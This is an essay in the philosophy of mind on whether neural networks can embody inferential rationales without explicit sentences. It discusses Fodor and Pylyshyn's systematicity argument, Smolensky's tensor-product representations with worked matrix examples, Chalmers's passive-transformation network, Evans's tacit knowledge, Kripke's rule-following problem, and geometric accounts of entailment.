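Egan thinks that beliefs could still be causes even if connectionist theory had no use for such representations. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, even though the chemical structure that realises it is of no particular interest to biochemists.

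She also claims, more broadly, that common-sense psychology assumes almost nothing about how the mind is built. It treats beliefs as internal states that have contents and cause actions and other beliefs. Children can explain people's behaviour this way by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any view about whether beliefs occupy separate structures. She accepts that common sense could still be wrong. If Martians moved people's limbs and mouths by remote control, people's beliefs would not cause their behaviour. But in her view, finding out that the brain is a distributed network would not show that beliefs don't cause behaviour.

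Egan may well have saved belief from this argument, but a belief can help cause a conclusion without being part of a rationale for it. Clouseau's belief about the train, for example, could help cause his conclusion by making him anxious, in which case it would not be his reason for drawing that conclusion.

Egan also discusses a more relevant argument by Martin Davies. Someone who knows what a bachelor is will infer from "Oscar is a bachelor" that Oscar is unmarried, and will likewise infer from "Elmer is a bachelor" that Elmer is unmarried. Davies holds that a thinker must have a single internal state that explains both inferences. Distributed networks often seem to lack such a state. In Smolensky's well-known example, the pattern for coffee in a cup resembles the pattern for coffee in a jar, but the two patterns share no identical part that stands for coffee.

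Egan answers that Davies has added a theory of mental machinery to common sense, which includes no account of how people master concepts. That is a fair reply if the question is whether anyone has beliefs. But Davies's demand is a reasonable condition on having a rationale, because it separates the carrying adder, which uses one stored sum for 7 + 8 wherever it comes up, from the lookup adder.

A network might meet the demand without repeating a pattern exactly. The unit that detects birds used the same weight on its "has feathers" input for penguins and sparrows, although their input patterns differed.

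### Inferring "P" from "P and Q"

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that connectionist theories recognise only one basic relation among nodes, that activity in one can cause activity in another. Their example is the inference from "A and B" to "A", which is valid whatever A and B are. They don't object to distributed storage. They use "node" for both a single unit and a pattern across many, and think it makes little difference which of the two a content belongs to.

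A classical machine for this inference has a tape with expressions written on it. Whenever "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. "A and B" contains "A", so the machine only needs to copy part of it. In the connectionist machine, one node is labelled "A and B", another is labelled "A", and a connection allows the first to excite the second. But the "A and B" node has no part that means A. Its label has parts, but the label is only a note for the reader of the diagram, and the machine would run the same way if someone relabelled the nodes "it is raining" and "cats bark".

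The difference matters most when there are many inferences to draw. A hundred simple statements make 10,000 ordered pairs, and so 10,000 conjunctions. The classical machine handles them all with one rule. The connectionist machine needs a node for each conjunction and a connection from each node, as many as the lookup adder has entries. Each connection is independent of the rest, so a machine could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or, as Fodor and Pylyshyn joke, simplify only the premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

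Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity and expect to find it in animals too, since it would be odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture with a square above a triangle but never the reverse. Their explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts, arranged differently. Logic also needs parts that keep their meaning. We can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the fact that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

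A designer could give a network a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this describes systematicity without explaining it, because the connectionist still has to say what ensures that minds are systematic. Their demand is fair, but the classical theory doesn't fully meet it either. A programmer can write a rule that responds to structure but applies only to expressions with exactly three conjuncts, so it misses those with two or four. Classical architecture makes general rules easy to write, but something else has to explain why minds have general rules instead of narrow ones like this.

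Clark, as Stich reports his view, suggests that systematic thought could be a kind of knowledge acquired partly by learning a public language that is itself systematic. Clark admits that he has shown only that this might be so. He also thinks the two sides are roughly level, because symbolic systems have great difficulty revising a belief in the light of everything else one believes, a task that Fodor himself considers central to thought. Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, argues that a property closely related to classical systematicity is the key to understanding how spaces of representations capture the organisation underlying a problem.

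### Sentences as matrices

Paul Smolensky offered a more direct reply, a way to store a structured sentence in a single activation pattern. He represents each word by one list of numbers and each grammatical role by another. To bind a word to its role, he multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a table called a tensor product. Adding the tables for all the words gives the pattern for the whole sentence.

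Suppose that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), and that the role of agent is (1, 0) and the role of patient, the one who is loved, is (0, 1). To keep the tables small, the example leaves out the verb. John as agent and Mary as patient are then

[[1, 0], [2, 0]] and [[0, 3], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Their sum, [[1, 3], [2, 1]], represents "John loves Mary". The same procedure gives [[3, 1], [1, 2]] for "Mary loves John". Both sentences use the same words and roles, but the patterns differ, so four units can keep the two thoughts apart.

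Multiplying the matrix by a role returns the word that fills it. For the agent in "John loves Mary", the calculation is

(1 × 1) + (3 × 0) = 1

(2 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 2

which gives (1, 2), or John. Multiplying by the patient role gives (3, 1), or Mary.

The same numbers can represent "P and Q", if P is (1, 2), Q is (3, 1), and the roles are first and second conjunct. Multiplying by the role of first conjunct then gives P, which lets the network infer P from "P and Q". It can do this with fixed weights, and because the calculation is the same whatever numbers P contains, it works for statements the network has never processed. The network therefore doesn't need 10,000 separate connections for 10,000 conjunctions. It does need some way of recognising conjunctions, since inferring P from "P or Q" would be a mistake, but the classical machine needs that too.

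Size is a drawback. If each word takes 100 numbers and there are ten roles, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers. Putting that sentence inside another, as in "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", multiplies the size by ten again.

### Can a recoverable part be a cause?

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's method doesn't solve the problem. In a written sentence, the word "John" is there on the page and can affect whoever reads it. According to Fodor and McLaughlin, the parts of a tensor product don't have to be there. Someone who knows the roles can work out the parts, but the network contains only the activity of its units, and this activity causes everything the network does. A part that is absent can't cause anything, so it can't explain why the network moves from one state to another.

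The simple roles used so far hide the force of this objection. In the matrix [[1, 3], [2, 1]], the first column is (1, 2) and the second is (3, 1), so John and Mary are both plainly present. Suppose instead that the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6). "John loves Mary" then becomes [[3, −1], [2, 1]]. Neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) appears in any row or column, yet multiplying by the new agent role still returns John:

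(3 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 1

(2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2

John's being the agent could still make a causal difference even though, as Fodor and McLaughlin rightly say, John's pattern isn't in the matrix as the word "John" is in the sentence. Suppose a ferry crosses a river 300 metres wide, moving at 5 metres per second at an angle that takes it 3 metres across and 4 metres downstream every second. It reaches the other side after 100 seconds because of its speed across the river. The ferry has only one motion, and nobody could remove the part that goes across and leave the rest in place. But changing that component would change the arrival time, whereas changing only the downstream component would not.

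There are endless ways to divide one motion into two, just as there are endless ways to divide the four numbers in a matrix. The position of the banks makes the speed across the river the relevant component. Similarly, the weights that act on a network's pattern determine which of its components are relevant. If they multiply by the agent role, as above, then replacing John with someone else changes the result, and replacing Mary doesn't. If nothing in the network responds to the agent role, an observer could still work out that John is the agent, but that wouldn't explain the network's behaviour.

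### From active to passive in one step

Chalmers tested in 1990 whether a trained network could use structure that was only implicit in its activation patterns. He used five names and five verbs to build 125 active sentences, such as "John love Michael", and the 125 matching passives, such as "Michael is love by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into a single activation pattern and to restore the sentence from it. Chalmers then trained a second network, which never received the separate words, to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive.

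In the first run, Chalmers trained both networks on only some of the sentences, and the system gave the correct passive for 65 per cent of the new actives he tested. To separate errors of compression from errors of transformation, he then trained the compressing network on all 250 sentences. He trained the other network on 75 of the 125 active-passive pairs, and it transformed the remaining 50 correctly. A random choice of passive would be right about once in 125 attempts, so the network had learned something that carried over to new sentences.

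Changing a sentence from active to passive also preserves truth, since "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" are true in the same situations. So the network performed a very simple valid inference without first breaking the sentence into its parts, unlike a program that finds the two names, swaps them and builds a new sentence.

It is less clear how general the network's ability was. Each name is the agent in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random selection of 75 would almost certainly include every name as both agent and object. The test therefore doesn't show how the network would handle a name that appeared in its training sentences only as agent. The philosopher Robert Hadley later raised this problem for several connectionist experiments. A person who has heard only "Zelda hugged John" has no trouble understanding "John hugged Zelda". The transforming network may also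 have learned to separate the names in its own hidden units before recombining them, and its success rate doesn't show whether it did.

### Yates's dilemma

Cummins, with Blackmon, Byrd, Poirier, Roth and Schwarz, defended non-classical explanations of systematicity. They pointed out that people are systematic in visual imagination as well as in understanding sentences. Anyone who can picture a red cup on a blue plate can presumably picture a blue cup on a red plate. If systematic understanding of sentences shows that thought has the structure of sentences, the same reasoning would require a different internal structure for every domain people think about systematically. Cummins and his co-authors proposed that a system can instead have structural encodings, which don't share the structure of a sentence or scene but allow that structure to be recovered. They held that only such encodings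 let a system be causally sensitive to the structure of what it is thinking about.

The philosopher David Yates responded with a dilemma in his 2012 review of Cummins's book *The World in the Head*. If the encoded structure of a sentence affects what the network does, Yates argues, then the network implements a classical system, and tensor products are just an unusual way of storing classical sentences. If the encoded structure has no effect, then it doesn't explain why the network is systematic. Yates believes the second case applies to Smolensky's networks, because Smolensky accepted that the structure of the sentence isn't causally available to the network. He adds that classical systems could use structural encodings too, so visual imagination gives Cummins no advantage.

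Yates is right that structure with no effect explains nothing. When a computer copies an encrypted letter, someone with the key could recover every sentence from the file. But the computer would copy random digits in the same way, so the sentences don't explain anything it does. Many activation patterns may be like this, so recovering a sentence from a pattern is not enough to show that the network uses the sentence.

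His other claim, that a network driven by encoded structure must implement a classical system, is mistaken by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition. They require the physical state for "P and Q" to consist of the state for P and the state for Q in some physical relation to each other. A network that encodes "P and Q" without containing either of those states does not meet this requirement, even if the encoded structure drives its behavior.

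Smolensky's matrices provide a counterexample. Suppose [[3, −1], [2, 1]] represents "John is married to Mary", with (0.6, 0.8) now standing for the first person mentioned and (0.8, −0.6) for the second. Marriage is symmetrical, so Mary is married to John. A network can draw this conclusion by multiplying the matrix by one fixed table of weights, [[0.96, 0.28], [0.28, −0.96]]. The result is [[2.6, 1.8], [2.2, −0.4]], which is exactly the pattern for "Mary is married to John". The same weights swap any other pair of people, and no group of units ever takes on the pattern for John or for Mary.

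So the encoded structure drives this inference, although the network never writes, copies or moves a symbol for either person. A defender of Yates could call any process that responds to structure "classical", which would include the network. But the classical theory would then no longer include the claim that thinking requires sentence-like representations, which Fodor and Pylyshyn set out to prove.

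Some networks may still fit Yates's description, since engineers can build one that first extracts each word and then applies a rule. According to *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, connectionists are not convinced that a network implementing a classical system could keep the features that made networks attractive, such as speed and resistance to damage.

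In the marriage example, the designer chose the roles and the weights, and can prove that the exchange works for any two people. But when training sets the weights, nobody knows beforehand which components of a pattern matter, or whether they correspond to anything like a role. Chalmers's network may use a similar method or quite a different one. To find out, someone would have to change the component for one name in the compressed pattern and see whether only that name changes in the passive sentence.

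## Must a rationale be written down in order to guide a system?

In 1895 the journal *Mind* published a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw its conclusion. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody responded to it in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The argument in Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* comes from Euclid:

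(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.

(Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept C, and he does. But he still doesn't accept Z, because he hasn't granted D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Once the Tortoise grants D, he asks for a further premise, E. When the narrator comes back some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

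Every premise that Achilles adds is true, but none brings the Tortoise closer to accepting Z. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* draws the usual moral, that one must first grant modus ponens as a rule of inference or one can never reach a conclusion. The same is true of a computer that holds the two strings about running out of coffee but has no procedure for matching and copying them. Storing a third string that describes modus ponens won't make it infer anything. Something other than another string has to act on the strings.

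So a system that draws conclusions must have some rules built into the way it works. But those rules need not be good ones. A program could stop the regress equally well by copying whatever comes before THEN when it finds a match for what comes after. From "I SHOULD STOP AT THE STORE" it would conclude that the coffee is out, when perhaps only the milk is. The regress also doesn't show that premises can lack a symbolic form. Carroll's premises are all sentences, and a defender of the classical view can accept everything his dialogue shows.

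### Built-in rules and stored data

Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to argue that acting intelligently does not always require consulting a rule first. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so if intelligent action always required a rule, consulting one intelligently would require consulting another, and so on. Jerry Fodor replied in 1968 by describing a little man in the head who follows a book of instructions to tie a person's shoes. The instructions break the job into smaller and smaller steps until the nervous system can carry out each one without instructions. The regress ends there, and some of the rules above that level may still be written down.

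In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor distinguished a machine's rules from the data it applies them to. A designer can hard-wire the rules, so that the machine follows them without containing any statement of them, but he held that the machine must explicitly represent the data. In the coffee program, the match-and-copy procedure could be a fixed circuit, while "COFFEE IS OUT" has to be in memory exactly when the coffee is out. This is why Fodor and Pylyshyn could define the classical view by the structure of a system's representational states and leave open how much of the system's program is explicit.

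Fodor's distinction narrows the dispute about networks to their data. A classical machine may also lack written rules, so a network's lack of them can't show that it has no rationales. As for the data, it is more plausible that a system must represent its premises than that it must represent them in sentences. The matrix for "John is married to Mary" represented a premise, and the fixed weights that swapped John and Mary acted as a hard-wired rule.

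In trained networks, data and rules can be hard to tell apart. The weights of the network that learned about dogs, cats and fish store facts, such as that dogs have fur, which a classical machine would keep as data. The same weights also transform one activation pattern into the next, which a classical machine would use rules to do. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a 1998 dissertation, argues that tacit rules, rather than explicit ones, are the kind a network can't implement. It rejects the usual view that networks differ from classical models because they lack explicit rules.

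A description can fit a system even if it corresponds to none of the system's rules or data. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses an example from Dennett in which a designer says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

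One way this might happen is for the program to prefer positions in which its pieces attack many squares. From the centre of an empty board, a queen attacks 27 squares, a rook 14 and a bishop 13, so such a program would tend to move its queen early. Another program might have a circuit that raises the score of early queen moves. The designer's remark fits both programs. But if someone changed the rules so that queens could move only one square at a time, the first program would probably stop moving its queen early, while the second would continue. Neither program contains a written rule about queens, but only the second has a circuit specifically for moving them early.

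### Ten names and ten predicates

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test for unwritten knowledge in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*, which combine to make 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

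Two theories could describe what a speaker knows of a language with 20 words and 100 sentences. One lists the meaning of every sentence, and the other gives the meaning of each word and a rule for combining words. Both assign the same meanings to all the sentences, so testing a speaker on what the sentences mean could not decide between the theories. Quine raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know* (Budding, 2025), Quine asked how anyone could tell which of many equally accurate sets of rules guides a speaker who represents none of them explicitly.

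Evans answered by treating tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions. A speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, or 20 that each contribute to understanding ten sentences. These are claims about what produces the speaker's understanding. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, explains that on this view a satisfactory theory of meaning has to be sensitive to the presumed causal structure of the speaker's physical states, probably brain states.

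The two speakers should learn differently. Suppose both discover that *Fk*, which contains a new name, means that Dave is bald. The speaker with 20 shared dispositions can now understand *Gk* and the eight other new sentences about Dave, while the speaker with 100 separate dispositions has to learn those nine one by one. Injuries should also affect them differently. If the first speaker loses the shared disposition for *a*, they stop understanding ten sentences. If they also lose the one for *F*, the total is 19, because *Fa* contains both. If the second speaker loses one disposition, they stop understanding only one sentence.

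These patterns are good evidence but not proof. A learner might use what it knows about *F* to *O* to work out all ten sentences about Dave at once, then store them as ten unconnected entries. It would learn like the speaker with 20 dispositions but afterwards work like the speaker with 100. Patterns of loss can also mislead, because a small stroke could destroy ten separate entries about John if they happened to be next to each other in the brain.

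A theorist can write the combining rule as a twenty-first statement: a predicate followed by a name means that the thing named has the property the predicate stands for. Evans's speaker doesn't need a twenty-first disposition to consult this statement, as long as the other 20 work together in the right way. If combining states always required a further state, the speaker would need another state to combine that one with the rest, and so on without end, as in Carroll's story of the Tortoise.

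Evans didn't count such states as beliefs. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use that belief to avoid eating it, warn a friend or murder an enemy, whereas the state behind *a* only helps the speaker understand sentences. Tacit knowledge is therefore a more modest thing to look for in a network than belief, and a rationale doesn't have to consist of beliefs.

### Shared causes

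Martin Davies turned Evans's proposal into a condition on mechanisms, which he called causal systematicity. When several transitions from input to output follow a common pattern, the system must contain a component that helps to produce all of them because of that pattern. Davies similarly requires a single state behind a thinker's inferences about bachelors. Budding illustrates causal systematicity with a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is systematic, one component contributes to every answer about the Eiffel Tower and another to every answer about the Brandenburg Gate. If it has memorised its sentences instead, it has a separate process for each.

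An experimenter can tell these apart by intervening. Changing the shared component should change the answers to all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised connection should change only one answer. This is Evans's pattern of loss again, except that the experimenter can choose what to change instead of waiting for an injury.

Davies also required that the inputs and outputs represent something, and that inputs with related meanings share a property that leads the system to process them in the same way. He thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last condition, because their pattern for a word varies with its context. Budding proposes weakening it. Large language models turn words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and she thinks it is enough that related inputs have similar lists and so go through the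 same processing.

But closeness seems too weak a requirement. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" are likely to have similar patterns, since they share almost all their words, and they support opposite conclusions. Davies's original condition may also be easier to meet than he thought, because a shared property doesn't have to be a shared piece of the pattern. Take the earlier pattern for "John loves Mary" and, with Sue as (2, 2), the pattern for "John loves Sue":

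[[3, −1], [2, 1]] and [[2.2, −0.4], [2.8, 0.4]]

The two matrices differ in every position, but multiplying either one by the agent role, (0.6, 0.8), gives (1, 2), the vector for John. So they share a property, and weights that perform this multiplication respond to it.

Lookup tables are another difficulty for Davies, because they have shared components too. To answer 47 + 38, the lookup adder has to find the row for 47, and it uses the same row-finder for every other sum that begins with 47. Redirecting the row-finder from row 47 to row 48 would change all 100 of those answers together. The adder would then print 86 for 47 + 38, which is the correct answer to 48 + 38. So the adder has a common cause for a group of related answers, and those answers change appropriately when the row-finder selects a different first number. But it has no component for any of the facts that connect 47 and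 38 with 85.

### Fitting a theory without embodying it

In a 1990 paper, Clark asked how a competence model relates to the processing that produces a person's or network's behaviour. In classical work, researchers expect the processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence model. For example, if linguists find that a grammar fits what speakers say, psychologists look for that grammar in the speakers' heads.

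Clark contrasts this with an account he takes from Smolensky and calls Newtonian. Newton's laws are a very accurate approximation to relativity for slow objects. If a passenger moves forward at a tenth of the speed of light in a spaceship that is itself moving at a tenth of the speed of light, Newtonian physics gives a combined speed of 0.2 times the speed of light, and relativity gives about 0.198. At nine-tenths each, the answers are 1.8 and about 0.994. The two theories almost agree in the first case, but relativity applies to slow objects as well as fast ones. Similarly, on the Newtonian account, a classical theory describes an idealised subset of a network's behaviour, but the network doesn't produce that behaviour by embodying knowledge of the theory, even tacitly.

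The alternative, which Clark calls a "rogue" account, posits two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which does embody the competence theory. Many adults may do arithmetic this way. They recognise the answer to 25 + 25 at a glance, but for 4,867 + 2,958 they write the numbers in columns and carry. A single theory of addition fits their answers to both, but only the second method uses the facts about place value that make the answer right.

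Newtonian, rogue and classical accounts could all fit the same high score on a logic test, so the pattern of errors again matters more than their number. If agreement with logic declines gradually as the inputs become less like the training examples, the Newtonian account looks better. If agreement differs sharply between two kinds of problem, that would be easier to explain if there were two systems.

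### Plus, quus and mistakes

Calling an answer wrong assumes there is a fact about which rule the system was supposed to follow. Saul Kripke questioned this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that they should have said 5, because by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a rule that gives the sum of two numbers if both are less than 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum they have done fits both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer.

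Recalling an instruction doesn't answer the sceptic. If the person says they learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, the sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or something that differs from it for large heaps. Any further instruction will raise the same question. Writing more down doesn't stop Carroll's regress, which concerned how premises lead to a conclusion, or Kripke's, which concerns what the premises mean.

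An ordinary version of the problem arises for neural networks. Budding imagines a network that correctly classifies pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but they also fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. These two rules would classify a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils differently, so testing the network on that picture could distinguish them. But however many pictures are added, other rules will agree on all of them, and a rule that fits the network's behaviour doesn't thereby explain it.

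A natural answer to Kripke is that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125. Dispositions go beyond the record of past answers because they cover questions nobody has asked. Kripke had three objections. First, people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that anyone would die before reading them. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, a simple dispositional theory implies that they are correctly calculating some other function. Third, a disposition concerns what someone will say, but meaning is supposed to settle what they should say.

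Defenders can restrict the theory to ideal conditions, in which the person has unlimited time and memory and makes no slips. But "makes no slips" already means "gives the sum", so including that condition makes the theory circular. Without it, defenders would have to say what a person with an unimaginably large brain would do, which nobody knows.

Another answer appeals to function, which can come from designers' purposes or from selection. A calculator that prints 5 for 68 + 57 has failed to do what it was built to do. Kripke allowed that designers' intentions could define a breakdown, but this raises the same question about what the designers meant. Millikan's theory of proper functions doesn't rely on intentions. In 1990 she applied it to male hoverflies, which intercept females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Every past flight also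 fits a rule that makes an exception for some angle no hoverfly has ever met. Millikan argued that the exception plays no part in explaining why earlier hoverflies found mates, so it isn't part of the rule that hoverflies have the function of following.

Her answer allows for error, because a hoverfly that turns the wrong way has failed by a standard that doesn't depend on what it is disposed to do. It works less well when success has several explanations. Suppose a programmer trains a network only on sums of numbers below 57. Either adding the numbers or memorising the answers would explain why the network's errors fell, so its training alone may not settle which of the two is the function of its weights.

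The mechanism can supply evidence that neither past answers nor training provides. There are 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 57. Even if the lookup adder gets all of them right, its other 6,751 entries could all be 5. The carrying adder uses the same 100 stored sums in every column, and adding the 3,249 pairs uses all of them. It computes 68 + 57 from 8 + 7 and 6 + 5, which it has used before. It has no part that checks whether a number has reached 57, so someone would have to add one to turn it into a quadder.

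A sceptic can still ask why the mark "15" stands for fifteen, or what the person describing the mechanism means by "add", and looking inside the adder won't answer either question. But the same doubt applies to a chemist's use of "acid", so it isn't a special objection to explaining networks. An experimenter can take for granted that "plus" means plus and ask whether a particular network adds.

### Four conditions

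A system can therefore be guided by a rationale that it doesn't write down, and the cases above suggest what it would take. They can be summarised as four conditions for embodying a rationale:

1. The interpretation is fixed in advance. An experimenter says what the system's states stand for before testing it, and doesn't relabel them to rescue a wrong answer. Otherwise any behaviour fits some rule, as it does for Kripke's sceptic.
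2. The organisation is general across contents. The same components handle many contents that call for the same kind of step, including some that nobody used to build or train the system. This comes from Evans's 20 dispositions and Davies's common causes.
3. The relation has a causal role. Some part of the system corresponds to the relation that makes the conclusion correct, and changing that part changes the conclusions accordingly. The chess programs and Clark's Newtonian account show why a good description of behaviour isn't enough.
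4. There is room for error. Some of the things the system does, or could do, count as mistakes and not as successes at following a different rule. A simple dispositional theory fails here.

Both adders satisfy the first condition once someone has said that the keys and the display stand for numbers in the usual way. They also satisfy the fourth, since either can be wrong. A lookup adder with a misprinted entry might give 86 for 47 + 38, and a carrying adder that jams and fails to carry would give 75.

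The lookup adder fails the second condition, because its entries are independent of one another and somebody worked them all out beforehand. The carrying adder uses its entry for 7 + 8 in the ones column of 47 + 38 and in the tens column of 74 + 83, whether or not anyone has tried those sums before.

The two adders also differ on the third condition. If someone changes the carrying adder's entry for 7 + 8 to 14, every sum that uses the entry changes to the answer carrying would give if 7 + 8 were 14. The lookup adder has no single part that can be changed to get this effect. An engineer could get it by rewriting 199 entries, but would need to know how carrying works to choose the entries and fill them in.

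The carrying adder passes only for sums of longer numbers, because it looks up single-digit sums. A network might likewise embody a rationale for some of its conclusions and have memorised the rest, so an experimenter has to specify which conclusions a test covers.

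## How could geometry do the work of logic?

The carrying adder has a separate entry for the fact that 7 and 8 make 15. An activation pattern has no entries, but it has a position. It can be near one pattern and far from another, between two others, or inside a region. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that relations like these could do for networks what entailment and incompatibility do for sentences.

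### Position and distance

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of an activation pattern depends on its position in activation space, a view called state-space semantics. One of his examples was colour. Human vision codes colour on roughly three dimensions (light to dark, red to green, and blue to yellow), so every colour is a point, and the point for orange lies between those for red and yellow. Churchland thought more abstract concepts could work the same way, in spaces with many more dimensions.

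Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody can compare positions across different networks. If two people's brains have different numbers of neurons, their activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and no point in one is also a point in the other. Having the same number of neurons wouldn't help much. In the two small networks compared earlier, (0.9, 0.2) stood for "dogs have fur" in one, while the nearly identical (0.9, 0.1) stood for "fish have legs" in the other. A theorist could match the dimensions by saying what each one represents, but then the theory would assume the content it is supposed to explain.

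Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that networks can be compared by distances, without matching up their units. Their procedure gives two networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of hidden patterns within each network, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. For the three statements in the small networks, the distances are 0.14, 1.06 and 0.92 in one network and 0.14, 1.00 and 0.99 in the other, so the correlation is 0.99.

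The three patterns are invented, so they aren't evidence about real networks. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks to sort colour samples into categories. They varied the starting weights, the number of hidden units and the way the inputs encoded each colour, and found that the hidden patterns were still arranged similarly across networks. Varying the encoding was important because networks with the same encoding might have similar arrangements simply by preserving the distances between their inputs.

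So Fodor and Lepore were wrong if they meant that two different spaces have nothing to compare. But distances alone don't determine what a pattern represents. Suppose a network represents black, mid-grey and white as three evenly spaced points on a line. If the points for black and white switched places, every distance would stay the same, so you can't tell from the distances which end is black. Laakso and Cottrell's procedure avoids this problem only because it pairs patterns by the colour sample that produced them. The interpretation therefore comes partly from the network's inputs.

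Distance is only one of the relations that a network's states might share with the things they represent. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that a system represents a domain when relations among its states mirror relations in the domain, and that it computes when this resemblance shapes what it does.

A slide rule is a simple case. On a scale one metre long, the mark for 2 is 30.1 centimetres from the start and the mark for 3 is at 47.7 centimetres. Laying those two lengths end to end gives 77.8 centimetres, the position of the mark for 6. Each length is proportional to the logarithm of its number, so adding the lengths multiplies the numbers.

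The slide rule meets all four conditions for embodying a rationale, at least for products that fit on the scale. Its maker printed the numbers beforehand, the same sliding movement works for any pair, moving the mark for 2 would change every product that uses it, and a warped rule gives wrong answers. The slide rule contains no sentences about logarithms. O'Brien and Opie argued in 2006 that connectionist networks compute by resemblance too, and that the resemblance can be in the weights as well as in the activation patterns.

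### From distances to regions

Distance alone can't capture entailment, because distance is the same in both directions and entailment often isn't. "Tux is a penguin" entails "Tux is a bird", but "Tux is a bird" doesn't entail "Tux is a penguin". Distance is also a poor guide to incompatibility. "The door is open" and "the door is shut" can't both be true, but a network may well give them similar patterns because they share a topic and most of their words.

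Regions are more promising, because one region can contain another without being contained in it. If a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, then one proposition entails another when the second contains the first. "Tux is a penguin" entails "Tux is a bird" because every situation in which Tux is a penguin is one in which Tux is a bird. Two propositions are incompatible when they have no situation in common.

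Discs on a flat surface are enough for a small example. The bird disc is centred at (0, 0) with radius 3, the penguin disc at (1, 1) with radius 1, the flyer disc at (−2, 0) with radius 2, and the fish disc at (6, 0) with radius 2. One disc lies inside another if the distance between their centres plus its own radius is no more than the other's radius. Two discs are separate if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii.

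| Discs | Distance between centres | Test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin and bird | 1.41 | 1.41 + 1 = 2.41, which is less than 3 | Penguin is inside bird |
| Penguin and flyer | 3.16 | 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than 3.16 | Separate |
| Bird and flyer | 2 | More than 3 − 2 and less than 3 + 2 | Overlap |
| Bird and fish | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5, which is less than 6 | Separate |

So all penguins are birds, no penguins fly, some birds fly and some don't, and no birds are fish. Part of the flyer disc is outside the bird disc, so there can be flyers that aren't birds, such as bats.

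Suppose someone now adds a disc for emperor penguins inside the penguin disc. It will be inside the bird disc too, without anyone having to arrange it. Write E, P and B for the three discs, d for the distance between two centres and r for a radius. The two containments are

d(E, P) + r(E) ≤ r(P)

d(P, B) + r(P) ≤ r(B)

The direct route from E to B can't be longer than the route through P, so

d(E, B) + r(E) ≤ d(E, P) + d(P, B) + r(E) ≤ d(P, B) + r(P) ≤ r(B)

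which is the condition for E to be inside B. In a list of sentences, getting from "all emperor penguins are penguins" and "all penguins are birds" to "all emperor penguins are birds" takes a rule of inference. Here the triangle inequality does the same work.

A network could use these discs by giving each animal a point and each disc a unit that turns on when the animal's point is inside it. If Tux is at (1.3, 0.6), the units for penguin and bird turn on and the unit for flyer stays off. The bird unit turns on whenever the penguin unit does because the penguin disc lies inside the bird disc, not because one unit activates the other. If the bird disc's radius were reduced from 3 to 2, it would no longer contain the whole penguin disc, and the network would classify some points, such as (1.7, 1.7), as penguins but not birds.

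Discs have drawbacks as a substitute for sentences. Two discs on the same surface either overlap or don't, so the separate fish and flyer discs imply that no fish fly, although nobody meant to claim that. A list of sentences can leave the question open. Combining discs also doesn't always produce another disc. The region for flying birds is shaped like a lens, and the region for everything that isn't a bird has no outer edge.

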